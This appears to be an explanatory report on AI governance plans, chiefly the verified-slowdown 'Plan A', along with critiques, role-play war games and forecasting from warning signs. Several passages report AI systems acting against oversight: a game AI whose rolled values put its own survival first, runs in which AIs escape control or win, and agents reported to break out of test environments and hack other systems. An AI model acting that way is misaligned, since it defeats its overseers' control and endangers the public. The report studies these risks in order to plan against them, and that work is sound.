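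Daniel Kokotajlo explained the plan's four principles in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Governments buy time by forbidding AI systems to improve AI at a runaway pace. Developers publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres, though customers' conversations stay private. The plan lets companies in several countries catch up with the leaders. The growth in computing power is reversible, so that if the deal collapses, each side can destroy the data centres the other has built since signing it.

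In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains how the two countries could check on each other without relying on trust. The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of the chips. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop, and Rodriguez and Cox report that it would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

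From the early 2030s, both countries raise the permitted level of AI capability together. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and set huge numbers of them to work on making AI safe. The systems work in sealed data centres, where others monitor them. Around 2040, once researchers are confident that the systems are trustworthy, governments give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while people continue to make ordinary policy.

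The planners give something like Plan A only a 5–20% chance of adoption, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt it. Together, these estimates imply a 4–17% chance that governments adopt such a plan and the world avoids catastrophe. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to a critic at Google DeepMind, concedes that events will never follow the plan exactly. The plan's defenders say parts of it would still help. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, thinks verification and strong transparency would help a lot even by themselves.

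The scenario also describes four alternatives, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. In Plan B, the United States sabotages foreign projects to gain time. In Plan C, the leading American developer uses up its lead on safety work. Plan D is an unrestrained race, and Plan S shuts down nearly all advanced AI research. The AI Futures Project has since called for equally detailed scenarios of several other plans, including an international project that would stay well ahead of everyone else. That project resembles the central project in the score table, whereas Plan A is a kind of verified slowdown.

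### If people turn against AI

Plan A leads to a life very unlike the techno-pastoral one. Its economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work. Everyone receives a dividend from the wealth that AI produces. If voters found this unbearable and elected a government that wanted a simpler life, the deal would help at first, because inspectors would already know where almost all the chips were. But the government would have to dismantle an industry that had grown enormously since 2030 and provided most people's income.

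Plan S would be a more direct route, in which governments ban AI research and computer scientists come to see it much as biologists see human cloning. The planners expect this to slow progress at least tenfold. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable LessWrong review, doubts that a taboo would be enough. The reviewer expects the line between permitted and forbidden research to be so blurred that enforcing it would take massive surveillance, much of it done by AI. Plan S could therefore begin as a retreat and turn into a lockdown.

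A reader of the launch post suggested making the retreat harder to reverse. The two countries would destroy many of their chips, chip factories and chipmaking machines, and split up the teams who know how to build them. If the deal failed, restarting the race would take 10 to 20 years. A planner at the AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about cheating, because a secret project with 100,000 chips would be far more powerful in a world that had learned to live without computers than in one full of legal data centres. The reader answered that spies would probably discover the project and that its chips would wear out in about five years.

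A deeper retreat makes cheating harder, as it did for the 200 communities that gave up AI, but also more rewarding.

The planners' main objection to a long halt is that agreements break down over time. Alexander points to New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. He adds that better chips and algorithms would gradually make a ban harder to enforce. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, draws the opposite conclusion. He doubts Plan A would work as written, because people and AI systems working together on safety would probably settle on wrong answers. He values it mostly because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

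### If somebody breaks the deal

Plan A does best against capture by one company. A developer that has to publish its methods can't keep a secret lead for long, and the ban on runaway research keeps any lead from growing quickly. A company could still cheat by hiding chips. A defender of the plan, replying on the LessWrong copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, estimates that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal.

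The planners let the legal supply of chips keep growing partly so that anyone hiding chips would fall further behind every year. If the hidden chips were 1.5% of the world's stock at the start and the legal stock then grew a hundredfold, the hidden chips would amount to about 0.015% of it.

The same growth makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the chips to flammable material piled up inside a city while a fire burns at the gates. He estimates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He reports the planners' estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The planners' published range for the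 speedup from each tenfold increase is wide, from 3.5 to 8 times, which would put the 2033 figure anywhere from six days to a month, still very little time for governments to respond.

Plan A deters cheating with a threat that the planners call mutually assured compute destruction. The United States puts its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips stop working unless the rival country keeps sending them a coded message. If either country cheats, the other destroys the cheater's data centres.

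Davidson doubts that a country would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking in a nuclear stand-off, but here it would stop each side from punishing a cheat. If China caught the United States cheating and destroyed American data centres, it would expect to lose its own in return, along with much of its economy. It would also come out weaker relative to the United States. Under Plan A, China would have a little over half as much computing power as the United States by 2040, but each country also keeps in storage roughly what it owned before the deal, and China's reserve would be only a tenth of America's. China might well prefer to join the race.

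This is a serious flaw, because the fourth principle depends on the threat. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb a cheater's data centres without human approval, but people would have to trust AI with the power to start something close to a war. He also proposes reversing the plan, so that governments freeze the supply of chips and let software improve slowly. Developers would then have fewer chips to use if the deal collapsed, and governments could allow more chips later much more easily than they could destroy existing ones. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware. Better software may also make AI harder to understand, while more computing power lets developers keep using models that reason in readable words.

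Davidson only leans towards this alternative and remains sympathetic to Plan A. The LessWrong reviewer is less worried about the speed of an explosion, since by then people would know more about making AI safe and might choose not to go at full speed. This is somewhat reassuring if a careful government restarts the race, but much less so if the first to move is a group that wants to seize power before anyone can stop it.

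Capture could also happen through the government. A reader of the launch post pointed out that the scenario never has the United States take over its AI companies, although voters dislike the companies and presidents have legal powers they could use. Transparency would make such a takeover visible, but it wouldn't stop a president who controlled the inspectors.

### If the inspectors stay

Plan A is meant to avoid a lockdown by inspecting machines but not people's private conversations. It has no world regulator. Each country supervises its own companies, and the others check the results. The post *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* criticized this arrangement as too loose. One of the planners replied that transparency and the threat of destruction would be a clear improvement even if governments had to settle everything else case by case.

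The technologist Ramez Naam, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Plan A is authoritarian despite its intentions. He says it violates at least the spirit of the US Constitution's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. Mowshowitz calls the comparison with twentieth-century dictatorships hyperbole, and says Naam is judging Plan A against an imaginary world where AI develops at full speed and nothing goes badly wrong.

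Mowshowitz is right that restrictions on data centres are a long way from a police state. But Naam is right that there is pressure towards tighter control, and some of the plan's friendlier critics would add to it. One reader wanted criminal penalties for researchers who shared new ideas, because an efficient enough algorithm would make limits on data centres useless. A planner answered that such rules would damage the public's ability to judge AI's risks, but was open to something stricter if it had political support and the harm could be limited. That support might grow if inspectors kept finding violations.

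Plan A could also fail if its regulators are too weak. The reader who wanted to dismantle the chip industry wrote a short story about this. In it, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about making its AI smoother to use, and some academics suspect that the model has become more capable. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are also handling complaints about biased models and about an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time anyone raises the matter with India, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method. Months later, there are signs that models trained with it are more inclined to scheme, and the president has to persuade every other leader to reverse its adoption.

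The reader concluded that regulation of this kind couldn't slow research more than twofold, and that governments would do better to control physical objects such as chips. This criticism applies scenario scrutiny to its inventors' own plan, and shows how heavily the plan relies on officials recognising a dangerous idea in time. Another commenter reported that Romeo Dean, one of the planners, had agreed on a podcast that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulators, not on transparency alone.

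Any conclusion drawn from the three futures should also be checked against a plateau, where Plan A looks like an expensive mistake. Governments would have moved whole industries abroad and given foreign auditors access to them to prevent something that wasn't going to happen. Mowshowitz accepts this, and says that people who don't expect superintelligence should oppose the plan. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is unsure what to expect. He would side with the plan's critics if he were sure that AI would remain an ordinary technology, and would be closer to its supporters if he were sure that superintelligence would arrive by 2030. Much of the disagreement about Plan A is therefore about how much weight to give each scenario, as in the score table.

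### Control and distribution

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI who co-wrote *Five Worlds of AI*, explains in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, 2026) why preventing one bad future often makes another more likely. He sorts responses to AI by whether they increase control or distribution. Restricting powerful models to governments and trusted companies makes misuse harder, but leaves a few people with abilities that nobody else has. Giving everyone access spreads power more widely, including to people who want to build biological weapons.

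One of his scenarios shows how the harm could build up. People blame AI for heavy job losses, opposition slows data centre construction, and developers save their scarce computing power for the richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack. The American government panics and, to prevent another attack, bars everyone except the developers and the security services from using new models. Rumours spread about what these hidden systems can do. China starts a secret programme of its own, and eventually one side thinks it has a temporary lead and strikes first. Each government is responding to a real danger, but the secrecy created by the ban leads to war.

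Barak worries most about concentrated power, so he wants restrictions to be narrow and to address measurable risks. He opposes reserving the best models for the military and AI research, which he considers the riskiest uses. If a system is reliable enough to help train its successor, he argues, its developer should be able to make it safe enough for the public. This argument is persuasive for a model that runs on the developer's computers, where the developer can watch for misuse and withdraw access, but much weaker for a model that anyone can download, because nobody can recall it. Barak works for a company that sells access to its models, although he writes in a personal capacity.

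He is cautious about pauses for similar reasons. Developers might disguise training as ordinary use, very intrusive inspections could themselves concentrate power, and a pause might protect the companies that were ahead when it began. Plan A still pleasantly surprised him, because it combines a slowdown with published research and wide access to AI. A plan can take different sides of the trade-off for different things, restricting the growth of the most advanced systems while spreading knowledge about them.

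Defences against misuse also ease the trade-off. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* notes that open-weight models prevent power from concentrating but are safe only if society can cope with their misuse. If laboratories check orders for synthetic DNA and hospitals can afford good computer security, governments have less reason to restrict AI. Barak and Buterin favour such measures, which would be worth having in any of the three futures. Mowshowitz agrees they are good but thinks they wouldn't be enough against a superintelligence.

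Barak suggests letting AI monitors look for people trying to build dangerous weapons, with strict rules about what the monitors may report and no human access to the rest. A verified slowdown could use similar monitors in data centres. Suppose this raised the slowdown's lockdown score in the table from 40 to 50, because inspectors would learn fewer secrets that an authority could abuse. The slowdown would then score higher than wide release on equal weights, by 57 to 53, and its worst regret would fall from 30 to 20. But if an authority could secretly change the monitors' instructions, the lockdown score might fall to 30 instead. Wide release would then score higher on equal weights and tie with the slowdown on worst regret.

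## Playing the scenarios out with people in the roles

The officials who gave themselves the power to cut off a developer's electricity had to guess how the developer would react. In a tabletop exercise, somebody else plays the developer and might buy gas turbines, move the most important work abroad, or offer the army free use of the company's AI in return for protection. The officials would have to respond before the game moved on.

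Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, argue that even a good expert can't work out alone how several parties with different goals will react to one another. They recommend role-play where the outcome depends on such reactions, nobody has a full list of the options, and the parties are in conflict. Capture by one developer fits this description well, but a settled techno-pastoral world is a poor fit because for long stretches nobody would be making any moves.

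### How Intelligence Rising works

The best-documented game about advanced AI is Intelligence Rising, which researchers at Cambridge and Oxford began developing in 2017. The early games had almost no rules. In one, three players took the roles of the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. Its story ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a fairly contented public living on a universal basic income, and a newly built AGI that nobody could confirm was safe.

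Later versions have four teams, usually of two or three people. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments. The others play an American company, such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one, such as Tencent or Baidu. Each turn covers two years. The teams negotiate, then commit to their actions without knowing what the others have chosen. Each team gets two policy actions, which can be anything its players think of, and decides how to divide its AI research. It can do any of this in secret.

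Technology advances along two tracks, one for language and understanding the world and one for AI that learns by acting in increasingly complex environments. Teams must finish earlier levels before attempting later ones. The fourth and last level is AI with effects on the scale of the industrial or agricultural revolution. New products bring problems that persist until someone deals with them.

A facilitator decides what happens, using dice and each team's scores for soft power, military power, cyber power and money. For example, if the American government tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may require extra rolls to represent opposition in Congress and a challenge in court. After a treaty, the facilitator can ask each party privately whether it is complying or cheating, and cheating is harder if the players have worked on verification. A team that deploys the most advanced AI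 has to roll to find out whether the AI is safe. If several teams deploy it, each one rolls, and a single failure gives everybody a bad ending.

### What happened in 43 games

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. Existing groups arranged the other 38. These groups included university courses, think tanks, student societies, four AI companies and two insurers. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to.

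The findings come largely from memory. Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game but did so for only 17. For the study, the three facilitators reread their own forms, separately listed what they had learned, and then grouped their answers with help from a colleague who had not run any games. As a result, they can report that something happened often but can rarely give a number.

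When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They told governments how important safety was, but put off their own safety work until the end or tried to get somebody else to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever took it. Some games went better because the players had paused before anyone built such a system, so a plan that relies on a pause should probably schedule it early.

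A lead in research was hard to keep. Teams stole one another's secrets in many games, and more than one team often reached the final level on the last turn. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons.

Players agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games, and when they did, at least one team with a large research programme usually cheated. The best endings came when players recognised the danger early, built up trust over several turns, and agreed on strict verification, but even then the ending typically depended on a dice roll.

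Players frequently objected to one storyline, in which a single company becomes rich enough to "capture the future". Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the objection may reflect sound judgement about markets or a failure of imagination, and they mention the East India Company as a precedent for a company with such power. Either way, players may never produce the single-developer future on their own, so organisers could begin some sessions with the capture already well under way.

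The study acknowledges its weaknesses. The same three people designed the game, ran it and wrote about it. They are alike in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they compared notes over the years, so their impressions are not independent. Most of the players were young, educated, well-off Europeans and North Americans, including those who played the Chinese government. The finding that Chinese teams took safety at least as seriously as American ones is therefore mostly evidence of how these players imagine China.

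Some results were also built into the rules. The designers assumed that companies would outpace governments unless governments acted early, and in most games this happened. Players in government roles struggled to think of inventive policies. A newer feature, a "policy tree" based on AI governance research, might have helped them, but the study leaves out the games that used it.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

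The AI Futures Project used more than a dozen exercises to help write *AI 2027*. According to its *About Us* page, it has developed and run more than 30 in all, with players including researchers at the leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. Each lasts about four hours and has 8 to 14 players. The original version opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman AI programmer and China has stolen a copy.

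*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a newer version that opens in January 2028 with an AI that works like a remote employee. Each turn lasts about half an hour and covers one to three months, so players can follow a sudden acceleration that might happen within a single turn of Intelligence Rising. Players can also take the roles of the press and public, and of the AIs.

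In *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*, Adler recalls playing the AI. Dice determined the AI's values, and he rolled one that would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. He points out that a real superintelligence would probably have had better plans than he did. If a plan to counter the AI fails even against a human player, it is seriously flawed, and a plan that succeeds might still fail against a real superintelligence.

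Most runs end with superintelligence. Sometimes governments are "asleep at the wheel" and power passes to the leading company, an outcome close to the single-developer future. Every run has cyberattacks, some have an invasion of Taiwan, and a few turn into a world war. The group has not published a count of the endings or a study like the one on Intelligence Rising.

### Exercises with government officials

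RAND's "Day After" exercises are shorter and simpler. Ten to sixteen people, many of them current or former officials, spend two hours playing a president's senior advisers in a crisis that unfolds over two turns. Everyone is on the same side and the organisers write the second turn in advance, so no opponent can surprise the players. This makes the exercises better for learning what a government would need to know than for testing how a rival would respond.

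*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. A leading American company then announces that it has built AGI and asks for government support. Players who thought the first to build AGI would gain a big advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the usual procedures. They also wanted the government to be able to check claims like the company's. Without that ability, a company on its way to capturing control might win official backing just by saying it was ahead.

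Another report under the same title, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), covers four runs of a scenario in which a cyberattack of unknown origin kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Players wanted to prepare for a conflict if China was responsible, but wanted China's help to shut down networks if an AI had escaped human control. They could hardly do both, so they looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as better defences for power and water systems. In the second turn they learned that the attackers were AI agents, which had by then spread around the world.

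Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), again under that title, report on ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by the accidental escape of an AI-designed virus. The participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Some forms of this surveillance, such as testing sewage for viruses, reveal little about any one person. But participants also asked for more intelligence work and closer monitoring of who was acquiring biological weapons, and a frightened government could expand both into something like a lockdown.

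*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises relevant to wide release, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France with 15 to 20 senior officials each. In the scenario, criminals were using an AI model for cyberattacks, and the state had publicly funded its developer. Acting against the company meant admitting a mistake, and the officials had to rely on the company's own account of the risks. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model appeared with few safeguards, and the government no longer had the leverage it had with the first model. Officials spent much of their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and concluded that governments should agree on the threshold for a national crisis beforehand.

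### A session built on the three futures

The officials' revised rule requires developers to submit even unreleased systems for testing. A team could try out the rule in a four-hour session with twelve players.

| Role | Players | Goal | Secret at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | 3 | Keep its lead and its independence | How many months ahead it is |
| Closest rival | 1 | Catch up | It has stolen some of the leader's research |
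| Open-weight developer | 1 | Win users by giving models away | Its next model is nearly as good as the leader's |
| Government with the testing rule | 2 | Prevent another disaster and win the next election | Its army already depends on the leader's AI |
| Rival government | 2 | Avoid falling under anyone's control | It has a hidden data centre |
| Movement for giving up AI | 2 | End the use of advanced AI | Some of the leader's engineers support it |
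| The leader's AI | 1 | Set by dice | Its real goals |

The session opens with an attack that shuts down a hospital network and kills 40 patients. Investigators trace it to a stolen copy of a system that the leading developer never announced or submitted for testing. The attack could push the world towards any of the three futures. The movement can call for a ban, the government can demand the power to search for other copies, and the developer can insist that only its newest system can protect the hospitals.

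After a 20-minute briefing, the players have four turns of 35 minutes, each covering three months. A fifth 35-minute turn jumps ahead twenty years, to whichever of the three futures the world was heading for. Without the jump, players would see a retreat or a lockdown begin but not what happened to the rule afterwards. In the last 45 minutes, the facilitator reveals the secrets and the players can challenge any rulings they thought unrealistic.

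The movement needs some real power in the game. In early versions of Intelligence Rising, players who could neither develop nor regulate advanced AI made little difference. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a similar problem. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement played a game in Warsaw adapted from the AI Futures Project's. Their usual campaigns didn't have time to work. Vegan employees of an AI company in the game went on strike with some success, but once the company had AGI it could replace them, and the government ordered it to fire them.

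A movement for giving up AI could fail in the same way, and three-month turns would make failure more likely because changing public opinion can take years. The team should therefore run some sessions with one-year turns. The movement should also have ways to act that don't depend on AI companies needing staff, such as blocking permits for data centres or persuading electricity workers to strike.

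A notetaker should write down what each team tried, what it knew at the time, and whether the result came from another player, the facilitator or the dice. RAND's notetakers also record what participants wish they had known or been able to do, which can suggest fixes to a plan.

The team should decide what counts as failure before play begins. In the single-developer future, the rule fails if the leader uses a dangerous system for more than one turn without the testers finding out. In the lockdown future, it fails if the government uses the power to cut off electricity against its political opponents. In the techno-pastoral future, it fails if after twenty years nobody at the testing office can recognise a secret chip workshop. A war over fishing rights would be a bad ending but not a failure of the rule, and a lucky roll that made an untested AI safe wouldn't count in the rule's favour.

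### Why frequencies across games are not probabilities

Counting teams' choices in these games is not a reliable way to estimate how often real companies would delay a dangerous system. Suppose 40 teams in 40 games had the chance to delay one and none did. A standard calculation would give 95% confidence that fewer than about 7% of companies would delay, but only if the games were independent samples of how real companies behave. They aren't, because they share a rulebook and a few facilitators, and players don't face the real consequences of deploying an unsafe system.

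The dice can affect a game's outcome as much as the players do. Suppose three teams deploy advanced AI and each needs a four or higher on a six-sided die for its system to be safe. The chance that all three are safe is (1/2)³, or about 13%. If the facilitator counts a three as safe too, the chance rises to (2/3)³, or about 30%, even though the players have done nothing differently. Nobody knows which number is closer to the truth.

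Changing which country is cautious can also reverse the result. In one run of the AI Futures Project's exercise, a cautious American government led an international pause, and humanity came through easily. In another, China was the cautious one but had too little leverage to get a pause, and the AIs won. Someone who played only one of these games might come away with far too much or far too little confidence in treaties.

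A single game can still reveal a flaw in a plan. If the player running the leading developer gets round the testing rule by renting computers in a country without one, the officials need to ask whether a real company could do the same, and a lawyer and an engineer could probably tell them within a week. They don't need to know how often other players would think of it.

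## Watching for signs of each future and revising the scenarios

The officials now know how their testing rule could fail in each future, but not which future is coming. To find out in time, they need warning signs, which are events or measurements that would show where the world is heading. They should choose these signs in advance and decide how they would respond to each.

A useful sign must be visible to people outside the company or agency concerned. If a developer trained its AI to obey only the chief executive, that would be decisive evidence of capture, but the few people who knew would hide it. The sign must also be more likely to appear before one future than before the others, and it must appear early enough for officials to act. When a company openly defies a court, it has already escaped control, and the court can't do much about it. If officials need three months to get a judge's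 order and cut off a data centre's electricity, a sign that appears two months before capture comes too late.

### How much a sign should change a belief

The likelihood ratio measures how well a sign distinguishes one future from the others. It is the chance of seeing the sign if the world is heading for that future, divided by the chance of seeing it otherwise.

Suppose the officials think there is a 20% chance that the world is heading for capture. They are watching for a sign that has a 60% chance of appearing if it is and a 20% chance if it isn't, a ratio of 3. Out of 100 worlds that fit these estimates, 20 are heading for capture, and 12 of those show the sign. Of the other 80, 16 show it. If the sign appears, the chance of capture rises to 12 out of 28, or about 43%. The sign is absent in the remaining 72 worlds, 8 of which are heading for capture, so if it doesn't appear, the chance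 falls to about 11%.

A sign with a 60% chance of appearing in every future would show up in 12 of the 20 worlds where capture happens and 48 of the 80 where it doesn't. The chance of capture would then be 12 out of 60, the same 20% the officials started with.

For this reason, many dramatic events are poor signs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence that AI has become very capable, but it is almost no evidence about who will control AI. The table below gives invented chances, in per cent, that each of four signs would appear within two years if the world were heading toward each future.

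| Sign | Retreat | Capture | Lockdown | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to shut down a large hospital network | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| The number of people using AI falls for a year | 60 | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| A leading developer keeps its best model private for over six months | 10 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| A law lets officials search private computers for AI | 10 | 20 | 70 | 5 |

Suppose each of the three futures starts at 20% and "none of these" at 40%. The hospital attack would be the biggest news story of the four signs, but it would leave these probabilities unchanged. The private model, the sign from the worked example, would raise capture to 43%. A fall in the use of AI would raise retreat to 57%, but also lockdown to 29%, because an authority might be keeping people away from AI. The officials would then have to find out whether people had stopped using AI by choice.

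### Signs of a retreat

Pollsters can easily measure one early sign, public support for bans. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published by the polling centre AP-NORC in October 2026, reported that a majority of Americans held that view. But people who want AI to develop more slowly may still want to use it, and people frightened enough to want a ban might accept a lockdown. Pollsters could better distinguish low-tech retreat from lockdown by asking people whether they would give up the AI they already use.

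School moratoria are even weaker evidence. In September, Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* reported that New York City had banned elementary and middle school students from using generative AI, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students. Parents who use AI all day may still want their children to learn to write unaided. Similarly, teachers have long kept calculators out of some exams without opposing them in general.

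The number of users is a better sign of a low-tech retreat, and it is rising. OpenAI announced in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, about 50% more than ChatGPT had a year earlier. This makes a gradual retreat look unlikely for now. It is much weaker evidence against a sudden one, since people might give up AI only after a disaster.

### Signs of capture

A company on its way to taking control would probably stop sharing its best systems before it had power over anyone, so officials can watch how long a developer uses a model internally before releasing it. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic began using its Mythos Preview model internally on 24 February 2026 and released it on 7 April, six weeks later.

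Counting weeks can understate the gap between internal and public models. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton compared Anthropic's day by day from late February to late September and found the internal models ahead by an average of about 5 points on a capability index. If that index rises about as fast as Epoch AI's, which the AI Futures Project said in August was rising 15 points a year, the gap was about four months of progress.

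The delay before public release may soon grow. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources, who describe debates about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) expects longer delays even without safety worries, because preparing a public release slows a company's research.

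A careful developer would also withhold a dangerous model, so officials need to know what the company does with it in the meantime. Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is too dangerous to build its own successor. A company that stops using the withheld model for research is slowing down, but one that keeps using it may be pulling ahead, whatever its reasons for withholding it. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI calling Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. His team moved some plans forward by six months.

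The officials could make this sign much easier to observe by requiring developers to report when their staff start using each new model.

Another sign of capture is a jump in research speed at one company. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Outsiders can't easily check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

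The threshold Anthropic had set in advance for this sign was progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In its share filing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Officials who set a threshold should therefore also name an independent judge who can see the evidence.

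Even a confirmed doubling would be weaker evidence of capture than it seems, because capture requires one developer to speed up more than its rivals. OpenAI's researchers were also relying heavily on AI, with 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. The leading developers remain closely matched.

News coverage can make one sign look like several. Within a week of METR's report, the Associated Press ran a story, Cotra published a post and the AI Futures Project released a new forecast. Someone who counted the report and the three responses as four independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise a 20% belief in capture to 95%. All four drew on the same investigation, so if the report has a ratio of 3, the belief should rise only to 43%.

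### Signs of a lockdown

New monitoring powers are the natural sign of a lockdown to watch for, but how strongly they point to one depends on whom they cover. Powers to inspect data centres and developers are as consistent with a free world under sensible regulation as with a lockdown. Powers to search home computers or read researchers' messages would be much stronger evidence of a lockdown.

In late 2026, the main American proposals concern companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from December, describes two proposals, neither of which is law. One is a bill that would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the other is a draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

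Restrictions on downloadable models are another sign of lockdown, because an authority could enforce a broad ban only by checking what people run on their own machines. In November, the chairmen of two congressional committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They also wanted the United States to build up its own open models, which a government preparing a lockdown would be unlikely to encourage.

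### What government measures reveal

The White House said on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. The companies' agreement is little evidence of which future is coming, because a company that hoped to seize power would also agree, if only to avoid attention. The audits could reveal more, and a company would find it harder to keep a lead secret if auditors can examine unreleased models and publish what they find.

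The US-China talks in Shenzhen in November are no more informative so far. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that President Trump said he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China called for keeping AI "always under human control". Such talks could lead to a verified slowdown, a joint lockdown or nothing. An agreement to admit each other's inspectors to data centres would be good evidence of a slowdown. It would suggest a lockdown only if the inspectors could also monitor people.

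Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November, which his office announced under the title *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Its central principle, that humans must always keep control of AI, doesn't help distinguish the three futures. Humans are in control in all of them unless a guardian AI is running the retreat, and the principle doesn't specify which humans should have control. The compact would also cover independent checks and the disclosure of incidents. Binding rules on either would be evidence against capture, but for now Britain only plans to seek agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027.

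Officials could learn the most from European Union enforcement, because it will test whether a government can make a leading developer obey. Since August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month, after their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

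Suppose a developer would have a 30% chance of successfully defying the Commission if the world were heading for capture, and a 5% chance otherwise. Successful defiance would then raise the estimated probability of capture from 20% to 60%. Compliance would lower it only to about 16%, since a company might obey until it was strong enough to refuse. The investigations may also depend on the gap that the officials found in their own rule. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that a research exemption places this kind of testing outside the law.

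### Grading *AI 2027*

Planners also need to check whether the scenarios still fit events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared what *AI 2027* predicted for 2025 with what happened.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a coding test, SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
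| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

They turned each quantitative prediction into a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the story and 0.5 means half as fast. Revenue was slightly ahead. The coding score was far behind, with about a fifth of the predicted gain. The speed-up that AI gave to research was also far behind, mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the story began.

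Their overall figure of about 65% depended on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, so they averaged by category to stop compute from dominating. A plain average of the predictions gave 75%. The pace for the length of coding tasks that AI could complete was 1.04 against their original model and 0.66 against a published graph that contained an error. Planners can avoid some arguments over such figures by settling on the measure and the averaging method when they write the scenario.

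The graders then adjusted the dates for the rest of the scenario. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and its rapid takeoff begins about 21 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, reaching that point would take about 32 months, until late 2027. The graders also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they estimated that the takeoff would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

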